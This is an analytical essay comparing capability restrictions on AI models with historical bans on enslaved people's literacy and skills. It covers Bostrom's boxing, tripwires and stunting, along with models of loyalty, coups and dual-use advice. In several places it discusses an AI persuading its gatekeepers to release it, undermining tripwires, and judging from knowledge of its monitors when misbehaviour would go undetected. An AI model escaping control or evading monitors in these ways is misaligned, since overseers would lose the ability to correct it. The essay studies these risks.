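# The trade-off between restricting an agent's capabilities and keeping it useful

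## What it means to restrict an agent, and how the cost is counted

People who depend on a capable agent without fully trusting it can reduce the danger by limiting what it knows, can do or can reach, but these limits usually make it less useful. In 1830 the North Carolina legislature made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read or write but exempted "the use of figures" (text of the act in NC Anchor, an online history of the state). In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic began selling the language model Claude Fable 5. The company blocked the model's answers on cybersecurity and biology and mostly replaced them with those of a weaker model (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*).

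The two cases are morally different. The legislators feared the people they restricted, citing "insurrection and rebellion" in the preamble, while Anthropic feared users who might turn the model to cyberattacks or bioweapons. But the practical problem was similar, because both wanted an agent that could do valuable work and tried to remove only the abilities they feared.

### Terms

A controller is the person, state or company that directs an agent and decides what it may know, do or reach. An agent is the worker, soldier or AI system that acts for the controller. Economists study a milder version of this relation as the principal-agent problem. The philosopher John Danaher, in a summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, gives the example of a buyer who hires an agent to find a house. The two have different interests, and the buyer cannot tell how many houses the agent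 looked at.

Controllers often respond by trying to change what the agent wants, through pay, punishment, training or persuasion. A capability restriction instead limits what the agent can do, whatever it wants.

A restriction can be general, limiting a broad ability that most tasks draw on, such as reading, or specific, limiting a narrow ability that the controller has picked out as dangerous, such as knowledge of poisons. A single capability score can hide this difference. *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees* (Burden and Hernández-Orallo, 2020) gives a toy example in which agents must reach a goal on a grid. The difficulty of a layout is one minus the chance that an agent moving at random would succeed. When an agent's success rate is plotted against difficulty, the area under the curve measures capability and its steepness measures generality. One agent succeeds only when the goal is nearby,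 and another only when the goal is in the upper half of the grid. The two could have the same average score, but the first is weak at anything hard, like an agent under a general restriction, while the second has a gap in one region, like an agent under a specific restriction. Burden and Hernández-Orallo also point out that a very incompetent system is itself a hazard, because it fails at the duties people rely on it to perform.

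How much usefulness a restriction removes depends heavily on overlap, the degree to which the abilities that make an agent dangerous are also the ones that make it useful. The North Carolina exemption rested on a judgement that counting was useful and fairly harmless. Biology can't be divided so cleanly because so much of it is dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge or skill serves both harmful and legitimate ends. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) gives two examples: making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from toxins in snake venom. A controller who withholds toxicology to prevent poisonings also gives up some drug research.

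There are five places where a restriction can act, and many controllers have used several at once. A controller can:

- limit a general skill, by forbidding literacy or by building a smaller AI model;
- withhold specific knowledge, for instance by leaving papers on dangerous viruses out of the text a model learns from;
- hide what a task is for, so that a worker at a secret plant minds a gauge without knowing what the plant makes;
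- deny tools or position, such as weapons, a rank that carries command, an internet connection or authority to spend money;
- limit who may use the agent, which leaves its abilities whole and keeps certain people away from them.

How quickly the controller can reverse a restriction depends on where it was applied. The controller can restore tools, an explanation of the task, or permission to use an agent within a day, but supplying a skill that nobody taught may take years.

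### Capability control and motivation selection

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an influential distinction between capability control and motivation selection in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI systems far more able than people. EA Forum's *Capability control method* describes capability control as "restricting what the AI can do" and motivation selection as attempting to restrict what it wants to do. Bostrom listed four methods of capability control: boxing, incentives, stunting and tripwires.

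Boxing limits the system's contact with the world. Physical boxing removes robot arms and similar devices, and perhaps adds shielding against radio signals that the system could generate in its own circuits. Informational boxing cuts the system off from the internet and, at the extreme, lets it answer typed questions only with "yes" or "no". Bostrom noted that physical containment makes the system less functional, which some sponsors may not accept. He also thought that a clever system might persuade its human gatekeepers to let it out.

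Incentive methods arrange the system's surroundings so that cooperating serves its goals. Bostrom's example, which Danaher quotes, is an AI that values only secret strings of numbers, which humans hold and hand out as rewards. The next string carries 99% of all the value the AI can still obtain, the one after that 99% of the remainder, and so on. All later rewards together are worth only 1% of what is left, so a long scheme to win more of them gains almost nothing. If cheating brings at least a 2% risk of losing the next reward and cooperating brings less than 1%, the AI does better by cooperating every time. Bostrom doubted that this would hold in practice. The AI might distrust the humans who hold the rewards and take dangerous precautions against them, and humans might be unable to tell whether its work was good. Danaher found the method hard to separate from motivation selection. It fits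 the definition of a capability restriction poorly, since it leaves every ability in place and changes only which actions are rewarded.

Tripwires are tests and monitors that lead the developers to shut the project down if the system tries to escape, gains some ability too fast or shows suspicious changes in its internal processing. Bostrom also warned that developers may lose patience with repeated shutdowns and undermine the tripwires.

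Stunting is the method closest to most human restrictions. The developer runs the AI on slow hardware, gives it little memory or feeds it only a narrow range of data. Bostrom notes that a system stunted too little can overcome its handicap, while one stunted too much is, in Danaher's paraphrase, just another "dumb" piece of software. Narrow data may not help, because a strong enough system given only facts about peptide chemistry could infer a good deal about other things.

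That dilemma is most severe if an AI's abilities all rise and fall together. In *Superintelligence 13*, an online reading group's discussion of the book, participants considered whether the dilemma becomes easier or harder to handle when an AI has many abilities at different levels. One thought it easier, because developers could forbid specific subjects, such as structured programming languages, and leave the rest alone. Another replied that this particular ban might be impossible, because understanding structure is probably integral to general intelligence. Whether a specific restriction can escape Bostrom's dilemma therefore depends on how much the forbidden abilities overlap with the ones developers want to keep.

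Bostrom's four methods do not include limiting who may use the system. His chapter is about an AI that pursues its own aims, whereas many of the restrictions developers now impose are meant to keep AI from helping people who intend harm.

### The costs, and who bears them

The cost of a restriction is measured against the same agent without it. Five kinds of cost recur across the human and AI cases, and they often fall on different people.

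Lost output is the work the agent would have done without the restriction. An owner who uses the agent directly bears this loss, but if a company sells the agent's services, its customers bear much of it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. Such an average can hide much larger losses for some users. Constantin reported that Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries at launch, so a biologist got a weaker model nearly every time, while a programmer might have noticed nothing.

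Restricting an agent can shift its work to more expensive substitutes, whether people or other systems. An employer who is not allowed to train a low-paid worker for a skilled job has to hire a higher-paid one, who gains what the employer loses. A customer whose model refuses a request may hire a specialist or switch to a competitor. Because a substitute recovers some of the lost output, adding the full value of the lost work to the full price of the replacement would count part of the loss twice.

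Enforcement includes laws, guards, inspections and technical barriers. When a state imposes a restriction, taxpayers fund the courts and patrols, even if only some of them employ the restricted workers. AI developers pay for most of their own barriers, but not all. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and the company's own teams together spent thousands of hours trying to break the model's safeguards before launch.

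Exemptions recover some of the lost output, but the controller has to decide who qualifies, watch for cheats and accept that some of the danger returns with the ability. Anthropic, for example, gave a less restricted version of its model, Claude Mythos 5, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. The burden of vetting falls on the controller and the approved users, while people with legitimate needs but no approval don't get access.

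The cost of failure in an emergency is the hardest to estimate, because it may be zero for years. It arises when the controller suddenly needs an ability it has suppressed, or when a restriction takes away a defence. Three days after the release of Fable 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals, and the company responded by disabling both versions for every customer. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*, wrote that the tools that help attackers also help defenders. The defenders who lost the model that day had no part in the decision. In war, a whole population may be exposed to such a failure.

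A developer that restricts its agents while its rivals do not may lose customers or fall behind, a loss known as the competitiveness tax. *Superintelligence 13* gives a strong version of this worry, which is that boxing, stunting and tripwires may only stall a powerful system until somebody less careful builds an unrestricted one. It also says this may be too pessimistic, since a restricted system might be almost as useful as an unrestricted one, or useful enough to help bring about a more stable situation.

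### What human cases can show about AI

Human history offers far more cases of restriction than the short record of AI, and they cover longer periods. But people respond to restriction in ways that change how much their controllers lose by it. They secretly learn what is forbidden, slow their work, run away or revolt, and where they have some freedom, they also work harder for better pay. A planter's losses from a ban on reading therefore came from both the missing skill and the resentment the ban caused. Blocking a model's answers on virology does not ordinarily slow the model's accounting work.

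The two cases differ even more in how lost output can be measured. A developer can copy a model, test the copies on identical tasks and keep restricted and unrestricted versions side by side. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes its two products as "the same model, but with different levels of safeguards", with the Mythos version open only to vetted users. The difference between their scores is a direct estimate of lost output. Nobody could observe the same enslaved person both with and without literacy, and those who learned to read differed from those who did not in other ways, such as where they lived and whom they worked for. Keeping two versions of a model also makes it cheaper to exempt some users from the restrictions, since the developer need not train a second agent from scratch.

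Another difficulty with controllers' records is that controllers had mixed motives. South Carolina passed its own literacy ban in 1834. Mormonr's *South Carolina forbids teaching slaves to read* quotes the judge John Belton O'Neall, who hoped for the ban's repeal and wrote in 1848 that it grew out of a "feverish state of excitement" over meddling by outsiders. If he was right, anger at people from outside the slave states counted for at least as much as any assessment of what literate workers might do. Elsewhere, white workers wanted to keep competitors out of good jobs. The persistence of a restriction is therefore weak evidence that its controllers found the added safety worth the lost usefulness.

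The other difficulty is that failures are better documented than successes. Mutinies and lost battles lead to inquiries and memoirs, but a revolt that a restriction prevented leaves no record. A collection of famous cases will therefore probably make restrictions look less effective than they were. The AI evidence may have the opposite bias, because much of it comes from companies with a commercial interest in reporting that their safeguards work and rarely hinder users.

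The lessons from human cases that apply best to AI are more about tasks and institutions than the agent's psychology. A historian and an AI developer can both ask whether a job needs the dangerous skill, what a replacement costs and who has to enforce the rule. We can learn much less from human cases about how an AI system would react to a restriction, or whether it would react at all.

### The wrong done to the agent

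None of these costs measures the harm to the workers. Slaveholders and colonial employers wronged the people they kept from learning, skilled work or command, and would have wronged them just as much if the restrictions had cost nothing.

In *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, Schwitzgebel (2025) argues that a developer could wrong an AI system in a comparable way if the system were a person, meaning a being with moral standing similar to a human's. He calls an AI safe if people can rely on it not to act against human interests, and aligned if its goals match human goals. He argues that safe and aligned systems lack the capacity to reject their designers' values and rebel against oppression, a capacity every person should have. He concludes that nobody should design an AI person to be safe and aligned, even if it would delight in serving, and that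 doing so would be the moral equivalent of creating a master race and a race of willing slaves.

The argument depends mostly on the premise about the capacity to rebel, which Schwitzgebel bases on self-respect. He argues that a being that matters as much as others should recognise this, and that failing to is a defect even if the being is contented. He supports this partly by inviting readers to share his intuitions, and concedes that classical utilitarians, who count only pleasure and suffering, will probably disagree. Defenders of AI servants compare them to human employees who like humble work. Schwitzgebel replies that such employees still put their own interests first and will quit if conditions turn bad, which a fully safe and aligned servant would not do.

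He mainly criticizes shaping an AI's desires, but his argument also applies to restricting its capabilities. He wants AI persons to have both the "power and desire to stand up for themselves", and a system that resented its treatment but could do nothing about it would have only the desire.

Schwitzgebel expects the question of how to tell whether an AI is a person to stay open for decades, and he does not claim that present systems are persons. He advises against making AI safe and aligned unless its designers know that it lacks humanlike moral standing. Designers could still build obedient tools that are not persons. He also allows an exception in extreme cases, for example if a safe and aligned AI person were the only way to save humanity.

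## When a restriction pays: models of the trade-off

A controller who is deciding whether to restrict an agent can start from a simple sum:

net value = output − (probability of harm × loss if the harm happens)

A restriction is worth imposing when the expected loss it prevents is larger than the value of the output it removes. This comparison includes only the controller's own gains and losses, so it leaves out damage to outsiders unless somebody makes the controller pay for it. A controller who expects other people to bear most of the damage will therefore restrict the agent less than those people would like.

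### A worked example

A hypothetical agent produces output worth 100 a year and has a 2% chance each year of causing a disaster. A general restriction would cut its output to 60 and the chance of disaster to 0.2%, while a specific restriction would cut output only to 95 and the chance to 0.5%. The best choice depends on how large the loss from a disaster would be.

| | Output | Chance of harm | Net value if the loss is 100 | Net value if the loss is 1,000 | Net value if the loss is 20,000 |
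|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 100 | 2% | 98 | 80 | −300 |
| Specific restriction | 95 | 0.5% | 94.5 | 90 | −5 |
| General restriction | 60 | 0.2% | 59.8 | 58 | 20 |

The specific restriction gives up 5 units of output to reduce risk by 1.5 percentage points, so it is worthwhile when 1.5% of the loss exceeds 5, meaning a loss above about 333. The general restriction gives up another 35 units to reduce risk by another 0.3 points, which is worthwhile only if the loss exceeds 35 ÷ 0.003, or about 11,667. Leaving the agent unrestricted is therefore best for losses below 333, the specific restriction is best from there to 11,667, and the general restriction is best from 11,667 to 30,000. Above 30,000, the expected loss from even the generally restricted agent exceeds its output, so the controller does better without it.

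The upper threshold is fragile because it depends on the difference between two small probabilities that a controller can rarely measure. If the specific restriction actually left a 0.25% chance of disaster, the general restriction would never be the best choice, however large or small the loss.

High overlap removes the specific restriction as a useful middle option. If the agent also needs the dangerous ability for much of its ordinary work, so that banning it cuts output to 65 instead of 95, the specific restriction is never the best choice. The controller leaves the agent alone for losses up to about 2,222 and imposes the general restriction above that. At the switching point the agent is worth about 56 to the controller, whereas a specific restriction that kept output at 95 would have made it worth about 84. Overlap can also help the agent evade the restriction. If the agent can piece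 the forbidden ability together from what it still knows, output may stay at 95 while the chance of harm falls only to 1.8%, and again the specific restriction is never the best choice.

### Rewards in place of restrictions

The probability of harm also depends on what the agent wants, and some controllers have lowered it by rewarding loyalty instead of restricting the agent's abilities. Slaveholders did this far more in some kinds of work than in others, and *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective* (Fenoaltea, 1984) presents a model to explain why.

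The model divides labour into effort and care. Every job needs both, but carrying ore takes mostly effort, while tending vines takes a lot of care. An owner can get work out of people by supervising and hurting them or by rewarding them, and chooses whichever is more profitable. Pain suits effort because it causes fear and anger, which raise arousal, and this helps physical exertion but hinders mental work. As an extreme case, Fenoaltea cites an estimate, since disputed, that no more than a quarter of soldiers under attack manage to fire their rifles.

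Pain also causes ill will, which matters more when workers handle things they can ruin. Fenoaltea estimated that American plantations had about $200 worth of property exposed to such damage per enslaved person, a quarter of the average price of an enslaved person. By his figures, the land improvements alone on a Roman vineyard were worth about five times the price of a slave for each worker.

The model therefore predicts whipping in mines and cotton fields, and payments, privileges or manumission (legal release from slavery) in crafts, trade and domestic service. Much of the evidence fits. At Potosí, the silver mine in what is now Bolivia, unfree workers carried and ground the ore, while the skilled men who cut it from the seam were all free. Ironworks in Maryland and Virginia seem to have preferred incentive payments to whipping, though the mines there did not.

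Fenoaltea was explaining how owners motivated people, but his model also applies to restrictions. Where a job needs only effort, an owner gives up little by keeping the worker untrained. Where it needs care, an untrained and resentful worker is a liability, and an owner who wins loyalty with rewards can keep the benefit of a skilled worker. Restrictions should therefore reduce profits most in skilled and delicate work, and profit-seeking controllers should use them least there. A later model by Acemoglu and Wolitzky similarly predicts that coercion is more viable in industries where workers need not invest in skills or arrangements that are useful to only one employer.

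One weakness of Fenoaltea's account is that nobody measured how much care each job took before seeing how owners treated the workers. Gold miners in the Chocó region of Colombia often won their freedom, which looks like a counterexample because mining is supposed to take strength rather than care. Fenoaltea replied that they sifted gold from river deposits, which is careful work. He may well be right, but his account is hard to refute if exceptions can be reclassified in this way.

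The model also assumes that each owner is free to choose, but governments had reason to forbid what individual owners would have allowed. An owner who gave a skilled worker more freedom kept the profit, while the neighbours shared any risk of revolt. Julius Caesar decreed that a third of all herdsmen had to be free men, apparently for security, although owners were willing to let enslaved herdsmen wander with the flocks.

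The split between effort and care has no obvious counterpart in AI systems, because it depends on how fear affects human attention. Changing what an AI system wants can still substitute for limiting what it can do, but only to the extent that the developer can check that the change has worked. This approach also helps less when the danger comes from users, because they can deceive a well-meaning system.

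### A less able minister

It takes a larger reward to keep someone loyal if they can tell when betrayal would succeed. *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), by the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, models a ruler who hires a minister to deal with enemies, some weak and some strong. The minister can fight an enemy or betray the ruler by standing aside. A competent minister is better at judging how strong the enemy is, and therefore at judging when betrayal would succeed.

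In an invented example, half of all enemies are strong and win 90% of the time if the minister stands aside, while the other half are weak and win 10% of the time. A victorious enemy pays 10 to a minister who stood aside, and the ruler pays 6 for loyalty. A minister who can't tell strong enemies from weak ones expects 5 from betrayal, so he always stays loyal. A minister who can tell them apart expects 9 from betrayal when the enemy is strong, so he betrays the ruler to strong enemies. The ruler can raise the pay above 9, or hire the less discerning minister for 6 and accept that this minister will waste money and troops on weak enemies. Because of that waste, the ruler won't hire a completely incompetent minister.

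Egorov and Sonin expect weak and vulnerable rulers to sacrifice the most competence. A ruler can reward and punish only while in power, so an insecure ruler has little to offer an able minister. The restriction should therefore do the most harm where the ruler most needs good judgement. Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, explains the same preference for less able subordinates by what subordinates could get elsewhere. An able subordinate would also be useful to the next ruler, and so has less to fear if the current one falls.

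In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), one of the two economists called their model a "toy model", useful for roughly understanding how things work but often impractical for precise estimates and forecasts. The model fits ministers much better than labourers. A ruler's survival rarely depends on a field worker or a miner, although anyone thinking of escape also has to judge the chances of success.

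The model is relevant to AI mainly because it defines competence as the ability to judge when betrayal will work, which is the ability that endangers the ruler. If a developer fears that an AI system would misbehave whenever it could get away with it, the model is a reason to limit what the system knows about its own circumstances, such as who is monitoring it. It gives much less reason to make the system worse at chemistry or accounting. Overlap is again a problem, because an agent that reasons well about its work may also reason well about its chances of getting away with misbehavior. Half of the ruler's calculation also has no clear meaning for a developer, who isn't choosing from a pool of candidates with different pay and prospects.

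### An able general with fewer troops

McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, reject the idea that a ruler should pick weak subordinates. They object that in Egorov and Sonin's model, a minister's competence does not affect the chance of beating the enemy. If an incompetent minister makes defeat more likely, hiring one to save money is a poor trade-off for the ruler.

McMahon and Slantchev argue that a general who seizes power inherits the ruler's enemy. Their model starts from the old worry that an army strong enough to protect a government is strong enough to overthrow it. They say the usual conclusion, that a ruler facing a dangerous enemy must either risk a coup or stay exposed, leaves this inherited threat out.

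In the model, the ruler chooses a general and gives him resources. The army's strength is the general's competence multiplied by those resources. Its chance of beating any opponent is its strength divided by the sum of both sides' strengths. The ruler's palace guard has a strength of 1. The general decides whether to attempt a coup, and then whoever is in charge of the army fights the enemy. Ruling is worth 1 to the general, and being dead or in prison is worth 0. Serving loyally under a ruler who survives is worth something in between, and attempting a coup itself lowers his utility.

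McMahon and Slantchev set the value of loyal service at 0.25 and the cost of a coup at 0.30 in their graphs. If the army has a strength of 3, a coup succeeds three times in four.

- Against an enemy of strength 4, the army wins with a chance of 3/7. Loyalty is worth 0.25 × 3/7, or about 0.11. A coup is worth 0.75 × 3/7 − 0.30, or about 0.02, so the general stays loyal.
- Against an enemy of strength 1, the army wins with a chance of 3/4. Loyalty is worth about 0.19 and a coup about 0.26, so the general takes power.

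An army that is loyal when it faces a serious enemy becomes disloyal when it faces a minor one. If the ruler and the general both know how strong the enemy is, the ruler can always prevent a coup. She picks the most competent general available, preferably from a group that already does well under her rule, and cuts his resources if he would still be tempted to rebel. She has no reason to choose a less competent general, because an able general with a small army can be exactly as strong as a weak general with a large one, and she pays for resources but not for talent.

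In this version the restriction often lowers the chance of victory only a little or not at all. Against the enemy of strength 1, the ruler's ideal army would have strength 3, but she has to limit it to about 2.2, which lowers the chance of victory from 75% to 69%. Against the enemy of strength 4, she can safely provide the ideal army.

The dilemma returns when only the general knows how strong the enemy is. If the ruler is fairly sure that the enemy is weak, she keeps the army at 2.2 and it stays loyal. But if the enemy turns out to be strong, the army has about a 35% chance of winning, compared with 50% if it had been properly supplied. If she expects a strong enemy, she provides more, though still a little less than the ideal, and the general turns on her if the enemy is weak.

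The greatest harm therefore comes from misjudging the danger, whatever its actual size. McMahon and Slantchev expect coups to be most common in long periods of peace, when ruler and general have the least evidence to settle their disagreements, and rarest in long wars. Two statistical studies they discuss found fewer coups during wars and crises but explain the pattern differently. Disagreement between rulers and generals is also hard to measure directly. The battlefield record of armies that their rulers distrusted is a separate test.

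The loyalty result holds only if the enemy threatens the general as much as it threatens the ruler. That assumption is reasonable for an officer from a privileged group, but bad for an enslaved or colonised soldier to whom the invader offers freedom, since a stronger enemy then makes desertion more attractive. In the model, the general cannot change sides.

An AI system may have no stake in its developer's survival, so a common enemy gives no assurance of loyalty either. The advice to keep the agent's skill and limit its tools carries over better, but it assumes that the controller decides what resources the agent has. A system that could acquire computing power or accounts on its own could exceed the limits set for it, so its skill itself would be dangerous.

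### Advice that reaches both sides

An agent can also be dangerous without being disloyal, if it serves people who mean harm. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) open *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* with a small example. The AI model Claude Opus 5.5 refused to suggest ways to make a coworker unhappy, but it gave a list of tactics to someone who claimed to be the target of such a campaign and wanted to know what to watch for. A bully could use the same list. Mattsson and colleagues ask whether a cleverer answer could always help the victim without helping the bully.

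One model of the problem is a game between a defender and an attacker in which whatever one gains, the other loses. Each side has a best strategy, usually a way of choosing at random among several actions. The defender's best strategy guarantees her at least a certain payoff, called the value of the game, and the attacker's best strategy prevents her from getting more. In large games, these strategies are hard to compute. The AI can compute them, but it can't distinguish the defender from the attacker, so the attacker can also get any information it gives the defender.

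The central step of the proof is that the attacker's best strategy can be worked out from the defender's. Her strategy determines which of his actions hurt her most. His best strategy uses only those actions, in proportions that leave her indifferent among the actions she is using. In almost all games, these conditions form a set of linear equations with exactly one solution, and solving them is believed to be fundamentally easier than the original problem.

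From this Mattsson and colleagues prove that three conditions cannot all hold, provided that the attacker computes at least as well as the defender and can solve such equations:

- in every game, the AI tells the defender enough to find her best strategy;
- in at least one game, the attacker still can't find his;
- both sides have access to the same advice.

In terms of the net-value sum, this is a case of extreme overlap, where teaching the defence also teaches the attack. But the theorem's first condition requires perfect help in every game, and the proof doesn't show how much safety a developer could gain by accepting slightly less. The harm is also limited, because a defender who follows the advice gets the value of the game whatever the attacker knows. The attacker gains the ability to hold any defender to that value, when his own mistakes might have let her do better.

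A second model deals with facts instead of calculations. In one example, two sides search for a treasure that is equally likely to be in either of two places, and they split it if both look in the right one. With no advice, each gets half on average. If only the defender knows the location, she gets 3/4 on average. If the AI tells both sides, each gets half, so public advice doesn't help her.

Selective advice can do better. In another example, there are four equally likely situations. In two of them the defender wins if she knows the situation, and in the other two the attacker wins if he knows it. If the AI reveals everything, each side wins half the time. If it identifies the situation only when it is one of the defender's two, she wins 3/4 of the time. This restriction makes the AI more useful to the defender than full disclosure would. But working out what to disclose can be very hard,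 even in simple security games.

When a defender's and an attacker's interests are not strictly opposed, an AI that is free to speak can leave the defender worse off than having no AI. Suppose she is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker doesn't know which. Without an AI, he plays safe with a minor attack, and her payoff is 2. Now add an AI that can publicly prove her strength and will do so whenever that helps her. If it stays silent, the attacker concludes that she is weak and launches a major attack. She gets 3 when strong and −10 when weak, an average of −3.5. If the AI could bind itself in advance to say nothing, her payoff would return to 2. A restriction can therefore be valuable because others know about it and can rely on it.

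These models predict that withholding advice does the most harm where defence and attack draw on the same knowledge and the provider can't tell defenders from attackers. Mattsson and colleagues suggest vetting users, as some developers already do for their newest models, or having the AI ask questions that a real victim could answer more easily than an impostor. Attackers can imitate victims, so the questions help only as far as the AI can check the answers. A developer could also give everyone slightly worse advice, but they expect competition to discourage such a "safety tax". Researchers have studied this pressure directly in models of races between developers.

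The assumptions fit human workers poorly, because the adviser in these games has no aims of its own and so can't be disloyal. The closest human parallel is someone writing a manual, who can't choose its readers. For AI, the main gap is that most requests don't come from an attacker. A person who wants a spreadsheet fixed isn't competing with anyone, so the theorem doesn't imply a trade-off there. Real systems can also hold longer conversations than the one-shot games allow, and they are much less capable than the unlimited adviser in the proofs.

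## Bans on literacy and on chosen kinds of knowledge in American slavery

American slaveholders depended on people who had strong reasons to escape or rebel. To reduce that danger, legislators in the slave colonies and states banned the teaching of literacy, a general skill, and restricted narrower activities such as preparing medicines and carrying the mail. These laws also restricted owners, many of whom profited from the abilities that legislators feared.

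### From writing to reading

South Carolina passed the first of the literacy laws in 1740, a year after the Stono Rebellion, in which 44 enslaved Africans and 21 white people died. Section 45 of *An Act for the Better Ordering and Governing Negroes and Other Slaves* set a fine of £100 for teaching a slave to write or employing a newly taught slave as a scribe, the same fine as for mutilating a slave.

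The legislators explained only that writing "may be attended with great inconveniences", but the rules on travel suggest which inconveniences they meant. An enslaved person who left a plantation or town without a white companion had to carry a ticket stating the place and the length of the absence, signed by the owner or someone acting for the owner. Any white person could stop and question the traveller, who faced up to twenty lashes for having no ticket. This system worked only if enslaved people couldn't write their own tickets. Enslaved people were already escaping from the colony to Spanish Florida, and the legislators offered bounties for their capture. Forged freedom papers also became a problem for owners. According to Andrews, in *The Value of Literacy to the Enslaved*, they were so common that free Black people with genuine papers often came under suspicion.

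The act did not forbid reading. Monaghan (2000), in *Reading for the Enslaved, Writing for the Free*, explains that colonial teachers treated reading and writing as separate skills, so they could teach one without the other. Children learned to read first, aloud and from print, usually taught by a woman using religious books. They learned to write later, from trained men, as a commercial skill that required pens, ink and much practice. Anglican missionaries wanted converts to read the Bible, and they expected Christianity to make enslaved people more docile.

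In 1743, three years after the act, the clergyman Alexander Garden opened a school for enslaved children in Charles Town, now Charleston. A missionary society had bought two teenagers, Harry and Andrew, to teach there. Harry learned to read the New Testament within eight months and then taught as many as seventy pupils, children by day and adults at night. He ran the school until 1768, and nobody there learned to write.

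Georgia copied South Carolina's rule in 1755 and refined it in 1770 with a £20 fine for teaching slaves to write or to "read writing". An enslaved person in Georgia could lawfully learn to read a printed Bible but not the owner's handwritten letters. These early laws allowed the reading that pious owners wanted for their workers, while banning lessons in writing, which could defeat the ticket system.

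Over the next sixty years, legislators came to doubt that reading was safe. They first restricted gatherings. In 1800 South Carolina banned meetings of slaves for "mental instruction" after dark or behind closed doors, but in 1803 it barred people from interrupting religious meetings before nine in the evening if most of those present were white. From 1818 Savannah fined people for teaching any Black person, enslaved or free. Virginia outlawed schools for slaves in 1819 but still let owners arrange individual lessons. Monaghan concludes from the lawyer George Stroud's 1827 survey of the slave laws that no state had yet completely banned teaching slaves to read. NCpedia's *A Bill to Prevent All Persons from Teaching Slaves to Read* dates a first North Carolina ban to 1818, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion.

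### Walker's pamphlet and the bans of 1829 to 1834

In the fall of 1829 David Walker, a free Black clothes dealer in Boston, published his *Appeal to the Coloured Citizens of the World*. He called for the emancipation of every enslaved person, quoted the Bible and the Declaration of Independence against slaveholders, and argued that ignorance kept people in subjection. Sixty copies reached Savannah. Others arrived in Wilmington on ships from the North and spread through North Carolina, according to NCpedia's *The Growth of Slavery in North Carolina*. Georgia offered a bounty for Walker's capture, the Equal Justice Initiative reports.

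Georgia's legislators responded with an act on December 22, 1829. According to the text in Georgia Historic Newspapers, it required any vessel that arrived by sea with a free Black sailor, steward or passenger to spend forty days in quarantine. Black residents who communicated with such a person during that time faced up to 39 lashes. Steamboats and warships were exempt. The act also punished the circulation of writings likely to cause unrest, and section 11 made it a crime to teach any Black person, enslaved or free, to read or write "either written or printed characters". Monaghan explains that the legislators expected some pamphlets to get through whatever they did, so they tried to ensure that few Black people could read them.

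Other states followed. The table lists the main statutes Monaghan traced and shows whether each came before or after Nat Turner's revolt in Virginia in August 1831.

| Law | What it prohibited | Penalty for a white offender | Before or after Turner's revolt |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, 1740 | Teaching slaves to write or employing them as scribes | £100 fine | Before |
| Georgia, December 1829 | Teaching any Black person to read or write | Fine of up to $500, and jail | Before |
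| Louisiana, 1830 | Teaching slaves to read or write | 1 to 12 months in jail | Before |
| North Carolina, 1830–31 session | Teaching slaves to read or write, except figures | Fine of $100 to $200, or prison | Before |
| Virginia, April 1831 | Teaching slaves for pay; any meeting of free Black people to learn | Fine of $10 to $100 for teaching slaves for pay | Before |
| Alabama, 1831–32 session | Teaching any Black person to spell, read or write | Fine of $250 to $500 | After |
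| South Carolina, 1834 | Teaching any Black person to read or write | Fine of up to $100 and six months in prison | After |

Black teachers generally faced whipping. In North Carolina, a free Black teacher received 20 to 39 lashes and an enslaved teacher received 39. South Carolina's 1834 law also punished shopkeepers who employed a Black clerk or salesman.

Most of the bans, including those in Georgia, Louisiana, North Carolina and Virginia, came before Turner's revolt, and fear of abolitionist print explains their timing much better than the revolt does. Turner's example does help explain South Carolina's law of 1834. He was a devout Christian who had learned to read so early that he couldn't remember doing it, and he and his followers killed 55 white people. Monaghan argues that his example brought even Bible reading under suspicion.

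Some of the legislators' fears were better founded than others. A literate person could forge a pass, and Walker's pamphlet was circulating. The connection between reading and revolt was weaker. The Stono rebels had used drums to summon others, and a ban on teaching in 1829 could not have affected Turner, who was already literate.

Several slave states had no ban on teaching during these years. Monaghan reports that Florida, Mississippi and Tennessee punished the circulation of abolitionist writing but did not ban teaching. Kentucky and Maryland never banned it, and Missouri did so only in 1847. Densu's *Literacy and Anti-Literacy Laws*, however, reports that teaching a slave to read in Mississippi carried a penalty of up to a year in prison. Monaghan records a similar term there for circulating seditious papers, so one offence may have been mistaken for the other.

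Where no law banned teaching enslaved people to read, owners could still forbid it. In the 1820s Hugh Auld of Baltimore stopped his wife from teaching the young Frederick Douglass, later a leading abolitionist, to read. He told her that the lessons were unlawful, although Maryland law did not prohibit them.

### Medicines, type and the mail

The narrower restrictions covered abilities that owners found both useful and frightening. In 1748, Virginia made it punishable by death for an enslaved person to prepare or administer "any medicine whatsoever", according to USGenWeb's transcription of the act. Legislators believed that enslaved healers had murdered many people with poisons disguised as remedies, and wrote that such practices would be "difficult to detect" if slaves could give any medicine at all.

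A healer who had meant no harm and done none, even one who had cured the patient, could escape execution by claiming benefit of clergy, an old English rule that spared some offenders. In Virginia, the court still had the healer branded on the hand and could add any other corporal punishment it chose.

This is a clear early case of a dual-use restriction. The court could not reliably tell a poisoner from a doctor, so the legislators restricted both and reduced the penalty only when the treatment had proved harmless.

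South Carolina tried to stop knowledge of poisons from spreading. It made teaching other slaves to use poisonous plants a capital crime, according to the South Carolina Encyclopedia's *Slave Codes*. An act of 1751 also barred apothecaries from employing slaves where they kept their drugs, much as an AI developer might leave dangerous texts out of a model's training data. Enslaved healers could treat other slaves only at the direction of a white person. These rules later expired, according to a note in Slavery and Freedom Laws on the clause of the 1751 act that survived.

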